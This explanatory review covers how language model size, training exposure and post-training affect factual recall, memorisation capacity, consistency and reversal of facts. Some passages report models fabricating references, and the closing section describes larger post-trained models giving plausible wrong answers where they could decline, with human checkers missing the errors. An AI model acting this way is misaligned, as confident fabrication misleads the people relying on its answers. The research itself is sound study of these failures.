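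The formula can also be tested on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wasn't used to fit it. This model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. If P is the total number of parameters, the formula predicts 0.91 on climate change, where the model scored 0.90, and 0.56 on rural dropout prevention, where it scored 0.43. Each measured score is based on only ten references. The model's average over all topics, 0.847, was far above that of any dense model with around 49 billion parameters. This suggests that recall depends on all of a model's parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token.

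Predictions become much less certain beyond the tested sizes. The published coefficients imply that a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic, while Smith and colleagues estimate about 50 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since any coefficients that round to the published ones give at most about 35 trillion. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the fit. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error in either direction, with the other two fixed, gives estimates from about 18 trillion to 66 trillion.

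### From invented references to obscure papers

Smith and colleagues divide their curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. On the floor, models mostly produce text that looks like a reference. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, and the checking service could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

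Over this range of model sizes, the quality of the references rises steadily with size. The service fully verified 30% of references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70-billion-parameter model and 72% from the 405-billion-parameter model. The share that it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The rest were partly verified, and many of these were real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author, so a model can evidently recall part of a fact.

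The papers that larger models recalled also had fewer citations. Among the correctly recalled references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell fairly consistently as size increased (rank correlation −0.79). A heavily cited paper probably appears more often in training text, so this trend fits the idea that larger models need fewer mentions to learn a fact. But each model generated its own list of papers, so a small model may be able to recall some obscure papers that it didn't list.

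The ceiling is where quality levels off because the model already recalls nearly everything on the test. The evidence for these three stages is not strong, since a straight line with no floor or ceiling explains 56.6% of the variance, only about three percentage points less than the curve. The recycled books and surnames independently support a floor, but the evidence for a ceiling comes mostly from a few of the largest models.

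### Why size and frequency might combine

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Because of this overlap, retrieving one fact also retrieves a little of the others. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.032 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,000. Stored facts therefore interfere with each other less in a larger network.

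Frequency enters through the strength of the stored fact. If a fact that appears f times has a strength of f^b, where b is some positive number, then the model recalls it when

f^b > 1/√N

A larger f or a larger N can meet this condition, so a bigger model can recall rarer facts. How many more facts it can recall depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. In OpenAlex, the frequency of the kth most common concept is roughly proportional to k^(−1.23), so the tenth most common concept appears about 1/17 as often as the most common one.

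If the number of usable dimensions also grows as a power of P, and the frequency of individual facts grows as a power of S, then the share of facts that a model recalls is proportional to P^m × S^n. The logarithm of this share is m log P + n log S plus a constant, which is the expression inside the brackets of the fitted formula. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic function doesn't follow from the theory. They chose it because it keeps the result between 0 and 1.

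The account is plausible, but a good fit is only weak evidence for it. Any mechanism in which size and frequency both improve recall and the score can't exceed 1 could produce a similar curve. The data also don't include any measurement of overlap inside the 38 models.

### What the reference test leaves open

The coefficients may not apply to facts such as birthplaces or capitals, because references have a fixed format and many copies of the same details exist online. All the prompts were also in English and used one wording, and wording can change a score greatly, as it did when GPT-2 was tested on capitals.

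The number of works in OpenAlex is also only a proxy for what was in the models' training data. Smith and colleagues had no access to that data and could not vary frequency while keeping everything else fixed. Newer models often have both more parameters and better training text, and an observational comparison can't fully separate the two effects. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is stronger evidence about causation, although it used only one model size.

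Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked its reliability, and the reported agreement figures exclude his ratings. The service agreed with human reviewers in 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, and it never passed a fabricated reference as real. The reference-level data for the open models are public, so others can repeat most of the analysis.

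### Closed-book scores of recent models

The reference test included several frontier models from early 2026. In the table below, accuracy covers only the bibliographic details, while quality also covers relevance.

| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy of details | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T | 0.891 | 0.847 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 0.924 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 0.876 | 0.762 |
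| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 0.884 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Undisclosed | 0.795 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Undisclosed | 0.548 | 0.432 |

Smith and colleagues point to a plateau between 0.76 and 0.81 among the largest closed models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scores above that range. Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the details more accurately than DeepSeek V4 Pro but ranked lower because more of its references were off topic. Part of the apparent plateau therefore reflects which papers the models cited.

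These scores can't extend the curve of recall against model size because most developers don't publish parameter counts. The three GPT-5 models do rank in the order their names suggest. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-5, but without their sizes we can't tell whether recall has reached a limit or the two models have similar capacity.

General benchmarks have the same problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short questions from a test OpenAI released in 2024, and models answer them without search tools. When the set was released, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of the newer GPT-5. That ranking shows that a newer model isn't always better at recall, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

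How the questions were chosen also limits what a score means. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) covers academic and professional subjects and keeps only questions that challenge frontier models. It also penalises wrong guesses, so its main score combines recall with the ability to decline to answer. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) takes questions that interest many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia, then keeps those that are difficult for models. A model that scores 50% on either test may know far more than half of the facts people usually ask about.

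Open models with known sizes are more informative. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested several on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 59.7% with 7 billion parameters, 71.5% with 14 billion and 73.9% with 32 billion. Size clearly helped within this family, though the increase from 14 to 32 billion added little. For comparison, the figure for Watson, the IBM system built to play the game, is 75.4%.

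Size predicted scores poorly across model families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.9%, while Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, scored 58.2%. The paper attributes this to Phi-3's training mixture, which favours reasoning and code over general trivia. Old clues and their answers are also online, so some models may have been trained on the exact questions. That would raise their scores without making them better at recalling the same facts when they are worded differently.

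## How many facts a given number of parameters can hold

Scores on trivia questions and references depend on both a model's size and its training text. To separate the two, researchers invent facts, train models of various sizes on them from scratch, and measure how much information each model retains. Dividing that amount by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter. Most published estimates are between 2 and 4, so even GPT-2 small has far more capacity than it would need to store every capital in the world.

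### The biographies experiment

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among k equally likely options carries log2 k bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts about invented people this way. A program picked each person's details at random and wrote them into sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

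| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information. For a group of one million people, names add about 7.3 bits each, because the program chose them from 160 million possible names. Together with the other facts, the whole group carries about 55 million bits.

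The measurement counts facts that a model has only partly learned. If the model assigns probability p to a person's true employer, out of 263 possible employers, it has stored log2 263 + log2 p bits about that employer. This is 0 bits for a blind guess (p = 1/263), 7.04 bits for p = 1/2 and 8.04 bits for certainty. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the facts, ignored the connecting words, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

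The models used a slightly modernised GPT-2 design and had 1 million to 500 million parameters. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth and width. Models learned a set of facts almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters would be enough for the million people above.

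To check that the models could use these facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people. The models could then answer most questions about the other half, although accuracy dropped somewhat in models filled to capacity. This required training on biographies worded in several ways. In their earlier work, models that saw each biography in only one wording could repeat it but answered almost no questions about it. Such models store nearly as many bits, so a model that stores many facts can't necessarily answer questions about them.

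### Exposure, precision and competing text

With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. It may be even lower for the rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues studied, which had fewer than 100 relevant training documents.

Rounding the models' 16-bit parameters to 8 bits after training barely reduced their capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The amount of computation per token has little effect on capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li built mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of just 1.3. This fits the high recall of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also a mixture-of-experts model. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that running the same layers several times, which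 adds computation but no parameters, doesn't raise capacity.

Other text in the training data can reduce capacity much more. Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of up to 20. The unrelated names seem to have slowed the learning of the useful facts. They can't have filled up the weights, because the models learned almost nothing about the other people. More exposures largely made up for the loss. After 1,000, capacity was within a factor of 1.3 of what it was after 100 exposures without the other biographies.

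When the other seven-eighths of the training text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, capacity for the useful facts didn't change. With non-repetitive text, putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a web page.

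### Counting whole facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits. They trained models with up to 500 million parameters on real facts, such as a company's founding date or legal representative, from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of training facts at which it could still reproduce 95% of them exactly.

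The number of facts a model could memorise grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with the number of epochs (passes through the data), but levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than 35 epochs, the models could hardly memorise facts accurately.

In a similar test on Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia's information boxes, the number of facts a model could hold again rose linearly with its parameter count. Extrapolating that line suggests that memorizing all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, trained for 100 epochs. That is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the company experiments, which had 308 million such parameters.

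Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The two estimates may be compatible, because Allen-Zhu and Li assume 1,000 exposures and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than one bit per Wikidata triple. If an average triple carries 20 bits, Wikidata holds 300 billion bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate for 100 exposures, a model would need 300 billion parameters to store them. Lu and colleagues' estimate is about three times that, and their requirement that answers be exact may explain some of the remaining difference.

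### Random strings and very small models

The highest estimate comes from models trained on random text, which contains no facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

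As the number of strings grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random triples perfectly. Every subject, relation and object was a single token. The models had one layer and saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and the researchers tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The smallest sufficient width d grew very slowly with the number of facts N:

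d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

By this formula, increasing the number of facts from 45 to 49,920 raises the width only from about 3 to 20. Basareh and colleagues contrast this with the proportional growth in earlier work and suggest that language models may have much more capacity than earlier estimates indicate.

The contrast largely disappears when the embeddings are counted. The set of 49,920 facts has 16,640 possible objects, so it carries 49,920 × log2 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. If the model's single layer of 4,617 parameters held all the facts, each parameter would have to store about 152 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had a row for every entity and made up 99% of the parameters. Averaged over all the parameters, the facts take up about 2.2 bits per parameter, and Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19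 for all their larger sets of facts.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and added relations to compensate. The embedding table shrank, and the width the model needed rose from 6 to 45. Assuming one layer again, the model with 9,216 entities stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the model with 96 stored about 1.8, so the information had mostly moved from the embeddings into the layer.

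### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but values can fall outside this range even with sustained training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if the fitted line is forced through zero.

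The type of material probably explains much of the spread. In a random string, every token counts toward the total. A model that learns biographies also has to learn English sentences, which takes up parameters but doesn't count toward the total. Scoring matters too, since Morris and colleagues give credit for partly learned strings, while Basareh and colleagues require a perfect score on the whole set.

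Training time also differs. Under Morris and colleagues' settings, a model sees each string about 512 times in a set of 4 million strings and about 256 times in a set of 8 million. One of their models memorised an amount about a fifth below the plateau with 4 million strings and nearly half below it with 8 million.

Training settings can affect whether related facts take up less capacity than unrelated ones. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues also found no saving for symmetric facts (such as two people being siblings) when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but after full tuning, these facts did need a smaller model. Lu and colleagues may therefore have found no saving partly because of how they trained their models.

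### Could GPT-2 small run out of room for capitals?

At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could hold about 248 million bits and GPT-2 medium about 710 million. Matching 218 countries to a list of 218 capitals takes 218 × log2 218, or about 1,700 bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-2 small's capacity. Storing each capital as three arbitrary tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would still take only about 10,000 bits.

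Even under less favourable assumptions, GPT-2 small could hold the list of capitals more than 2,500 times. Allen-Zhu and Li count the model as having 88 million parameters, because their biographies use only 3,275 of the tokens in its vocabulary. With 100 exposures to each fact and the worst effect of junk text, its capacity would be 0.05 bits per parameter, or 4.4 million bits in total.

So if GPT-2 small fails to recall a country's capital, lack of capacity is not the reason. Its training data, WebText, may have mentioned the capital too rarely, especially since it excludes Wikipedia pages. The model may also have stored the capital but failed to retrieve it, as happened with many capitals when Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium.

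Another possible cause is competition with everything else in the training text. GPT-2's parameters also have to store spelling, grammar and millions of other facts, and training favours whatever most improves how well the model predicts the next token. Morris and colleagues saw a related effect in models trained on ordinary web text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

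### How overlapping facts interfere

Smith and colleagues attributed the better recall of larger models to weaker interference between overlapping facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse such overlap in a single weight matrix. Each subject i has a random vector e(i) of length 1, and its answer has another, u(i). The matrix is the sum of one term per fact:

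W = Σ u(i) e(i)ᵀ

Multiplying W by the vector of subject j retrieves its answer plus some interference:

W e(j) = u(j) + Σ ( e(i) · e(j) ) u(i), summed over all i other than j

If the subject vectors were all perpendicular, the second part would be zero, but a space with d dimensions can contain only d such vectors. Nichani and colleagues prove that letting the vectors overlap raises the number of facts from d to roughly d², apart from logarithmic factors. Since W has d² entries, capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In this form of superposition, all the facts share the same entries of W.

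Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so the N facts in the matrix together add noise of about √N/d to the score of any wrong answer. Suppose the matrix holds 10,000 common facts at strength 1 and a rarer fact at strength 0.45, and the model picks the highest-scoring answer. With 10,000 wrong answers, the highest score among them is typically nearly four times the noise level.

| Width | Noise | Highest wrong score | Common fact | Rarer fact |
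|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (as in GPT-2 small) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 (as in GPT-2 medium) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.45 |

Both matrices usually return the common facts correctly. The rarer fact has the same strength in both, but a wrong answer tends to outscore the right one in the narrower matrix but not in the wider one. These are typical values, since noise also shifts the score of the right answer.

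Nichani and colleagues also show that a memory with limited space does best by storing the most frequent facts, so more space lets it include rarer ones. This matches the earlier finding that larger models recall papers with fewer citations. But the proof uses fixed random vectors, while GPT-2 has trained embeddings and many layers. The researchers leave open whether large language models store facts this way.

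In theory, far fewer parameters could be enough. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024), Kajitsuka and Sato give a construction that stores N facts with a parameter count that grows roughly as √N. They also count the bits needed to write down each parameter. Nichani and colleagues point out that each parameter needs more digits as N grows, so the total number of bits still grows in proportion to N. Such a network would also be hard to train with ordinary numerical precision.

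### Removing weights from a trained model

Comparing separately trained models leaves some doubt about whether size caused a difference in recall. Pruning, which removes weights from a model after training, avoids part of this problem because the model has already seen all its training text. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned Meta's OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Their method adjusts the remaining weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

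They looked for the largest share of weights that they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of the original, in relative terms:

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA without documents | 30% |
| WebQuestions without documents | 40% |
| TriviaQA with the answer in the prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions with the answer in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the prompt | 70% |

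As weights were removed, the models' recall of facts stored in them declined first. The models could still learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt after losing 60% to 70% of their weights. Jin and colleagues conjecture that every independent fact needs its own share of parameters, whereas one small mechanism can handle many tasks that depend on the prompt.

Separately trained OPT models showed the same pattern. On questions asked without documents, the 13-billion-parameter model was more than 5% less accurate than the 30-billion-parameter model. When the prompt contained the answer, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

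Pruning also gives a first hint about where facts are stored. In LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. But this model has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, so pruning the MLPs removed about twice as many weights.

Both attention layers and MLPs can store facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters, provided there are enough of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP from their GPT-2 models, capacity per parameter stayed the same if the models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but fell by a factor of more than 1.5 if they saw it 100 times. MLPs may therefore help a model learn facts from fewer exposures.

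### What a model learns before it learns the fact

A model can learn facts in stages rather than at a steady rate. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified attention model on invented facts with 16 subjects and 4 relations, each relation with its own 8 possible answers. At first the model spread its probability over all 32 answers. It then went through a plateau, having learned which 8 answers suited the relation but ignoring the subject. It connected each subject with the right answer only later.

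On the plateau, such a model would name a random capital when asked for the capital of France. The researchers call this a hallucination stage and also observed it in a more realistic attention model. Their proof assumes many more subjects than relations, which is true of countries and capitals.

Later training can also undo what a model has learned. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one type of fact and then on another, the second type overwrote much of the first. The model can relearn frequent facts when they reappear, but a rare fact may not reappear before training ends.

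## Whether larger models are also more consistent and less often confidently wrong

A model that recalls many facts can still change its answer when someone rewords the question, or guess when it doesn't know. Larger models are slightly more consistent when questions are reworded. They also keep to memorised answers more often when the prompt contradicts them, which is useful only if the memorised answer is right. There is little sign that size helps a model recall a fact in the reverse of the order it learned. Whether a model guesses or declines to answer seems to depend more on its later training than on its size.

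### Different wordings of the same question

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They used ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. The patterns for each relation mean roughly the same thing, so a model should name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" as after "Homeland originally aired on". For each fact, they compared the model's answers to every pair of patterns and counted how often the two matched. The model could choose only among the possible answers for that relation, which made the task easier.

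Two matching wrong answers count as consistent, so a model that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 100%. A consistency score therefore means little without an accuracy score.

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed duplicate facts from ParaRel and tested LLaMA models on 30 relations. The last two rows below show their results. The other rows come from Elazar and colleagues and include RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT.

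| Model | Consistency | Correct in the standard wording | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.5% | 45.8% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 61.1% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 52.1% | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.3% | 43.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |

Consistency rose by only 4 percentage points as LLaMA grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Some of that rise follows automatically from better accuracy, because two correct answers always match. The facts that the larger model got right were hardly more robust to rewording. Of the facts that LLaMA 7B got right in the standard wording, about 54% were right in every wording, compared with about 57% for LLaMA 65B. These percentages are approximate because they are ratios of averages.

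Letting a model look things up helped more. Atlas, a model with 330 million parameters that reads 20 Wikipedia passages before answering, reached a consistency of 74%. Without the passages it scored 60%, about the same as BERT-large.

The test itself causes some of the inconsistency. ParaRel fills in its patterns automatically, which produces unnatural sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that these sentences made all the models less consistent.

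Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from two factual and two mathematical tests. Human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases had exactly the same meaning. Averaged over the four tests, consistency improved with size in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. But that average includes mathematics, and on SimpleQA, the harder of the factual tests, none of these Qwen3 models got more than 5% of the questions right. The average is therefore little evidence of how consistently they recall the facts they do know.

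Average accuracy can also stay similar while the grades of many individual questions change. GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, and only slightly fewer, 6.8%, when the researchers took the most common grade across all wordings of a question. Yet the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two methods for 21.8% of the questions. Changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9 points of this, the sum of the two accuracy scores. In the remaining cases, at least 5.9% of all questions, the model gave a wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another.

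*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent (correlation −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (+0.79). The paper concludes that models become more robust to wording as they grow, but these correlations relate consistency to accuracy, not to size. The negative correlation may arise because a weak model can be very consistent by repeating the same wrong answer.

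### Keeping to a fact when the prompt contradicts it

Larger models tend to give the memorised answer more often when a prompt begins with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.53 between model size and the share of memorised answers across 31 models and six relations. The correlation ranged from +0.43 for official languages to +0.81 for book authors and company founders.

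That figure mixes the effect of size with differences between families. The Pythia models saw 300 billion tokens of text in training, and the Qwen3 models reportedly saw 36 trillion. Comparing models within the Pythia family avoids this problem. There the correlation was +0.82 for capitals but −0.56 for company headquarters, with an average of +0.50 over the six relations. The average for the Qwen3 models before post-training was +0.85. (Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step.)

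Post-training can matter as much as size. On average, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. For book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. The researchers gave every model plain text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive, so the post-trained models may behave differently in ordinary use.

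The wording of the question had a large effect in the bigger models. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the capital after the false statement and compared the highest and lowest shares of memorised answers. The difference was between 6.6 and 16.4 percentage points in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia it grew from 22.6 points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 at 12 billion. The largest difference was the 95 points already described for Qwen3-14B.

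GPT-2 small nearly always repeats the prompt, so its answers have little room to vary, and this low variation doesn't show that small models are more stable. Larger models may also be more sensitive partly because they process the prompt more accurately. When the researchers changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160M's results hardly changed, while Pythia-12B favoured "London" 42 points less often.

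Larger models are only somewhat harder to mislead. When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 points.

### How copying competes with recall

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B for the parts that determine whether the model follows the prompt or the stored fact. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small answered with the fact ("Apple") in 4% of cases and Pythia-6.9B in 30%. The prompt begins with "Redefine", so "Google" is arguably the better answer, and the higher figure isn't necessarily a better score.

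The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head's output to see whether the head favoured "Google" or "Apple". In GPT-2 small, a few heads in layers 9 and 10 attended to "Google" in the first sentence and copied it to the end of the prompt. Two other heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, also attended to "Google" but lowered its logit, and neither raised the logit of "Apple" much. The model favoured "Apple" over "Google" mainly when these two heads suppressed "Google".

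To test this, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five. GPT-2 small then gave the fact in about 50% of cases. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar effect. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When a prompt contradicts a fact, much of what looks like missing knowledge may therefore be stored knowledge that is overridden by copying from the prompt.

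Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model completes correctly when nothing contradicts them, but GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly. On a corrected set, strengthening the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, so this error made little difference.

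The choice of topics was a bigger problem. Over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and the answer to most of those was the maker of a product whose name already includes the maker's, such as the "Honda Aviator". A model can copy "Honda" from the product's name without recalling anything. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, strengthening the two heads made the fact win most of the time only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms.

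In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly favoured the false answer, but support for the fact was spread thinly over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that favoured the fact most, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The choice between the two answers may depend on more heads in this model, or the logit lens may be missing the heads that matter. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B.

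Rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the attention heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of cases without any change to its heads. Repeating the opening of a sentence word for word makes a model more likely to finish it the same way, so the original prompts probably exaggerated how readily these models give another answer instead of the fact.

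### Asking for a fact in reverse

A model that correctly completes "The capital of Poland is" may still fail to complete "Warsaw is the capital of" if its training text never stated the fact in that order. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023 and reported that it occurred across model sizes and families.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names doesn't always make a fair test. The reversed question has to use the inverse relation. "The official language of Brazil is Portuguese" doesn't reverse to "The official language of Portuguese is Brazil", and the question "Which country has Portuguese as an official language?" has several right answers.

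The simple associative memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed helps to explain why more parameters might not be enough. It stores this fact as the term u(Warsaw) e(Poland)ᵀ, which returns Warsaw's vector when the input is Poland's. If the input is Warsaw's vector instead, the result is

u(Warsaw) ( e(Poland) · e(Warsaw) )

This term still points toward Warsaw, and it is close to zero because the two input vectors barely overlap. No part of it returns Poland. A wider matrix makes the overlap smaller but doesn't add an association that returns Poland.

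*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified transformer is trained only on forward facts, the block of the weight matrix that would have to hold the reverse facts is zero. The right answer to a reversed question therefore scores no higher than the wrong ones.

Changing the training method can help models answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. This worked only if the training explicitly made models predict the subject as well as the object. Even then, the hidden states looked as if the models had stored the two directions separately. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that learning a fact in both directions saves no capacity.

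If so, a larger model can store more reversed facts, but those facts still have to appear in its training data. There is little direct evidence on how size affects current models' ability to reverse stored facts. The 2025 paper *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* is sometimes relevant, but its test puts the fact in the prompt.

In that test, *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* gives the model a statement about a father and son, then asks for the relation in reverse. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name, while Mistral-7B, a much larger model trained on far more text, largely avoided this error. Larger models may be better at reversing a relation stated in the prompt without being better at retrieving one in reverse from their weights.

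### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. When it came out in 2021, it became known for showing that the largest models were generally the least truthful, plausibly because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly.

That pattern no longer holds everywhere. Faghih and colleagues included 511 TruthfulQA questions in their tests, with these results for Qwen3 in the original wording:

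| Qwen3 model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% |
| 1.7B | 16.9% |
| 4B | 35.7% |
| 8B | 47.4% |
| 14B | 62.6% |
| 32B | 65.2% |

Apart from a small dip at 1.7 billion parameters, the larger models did much better. It is hard to say how much of this comes from size, because newer models may have seen the questions in training and larger models may memorise them better. Developers also use post-training to discourage this kind of mistake.

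### Guessing and declining to answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that size can hurt reliability, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, city geography, science questions and editing information, and classified the responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The larger, post-trained models gave more correct answers than the early ones, but they avoided far fewer questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People who checked the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

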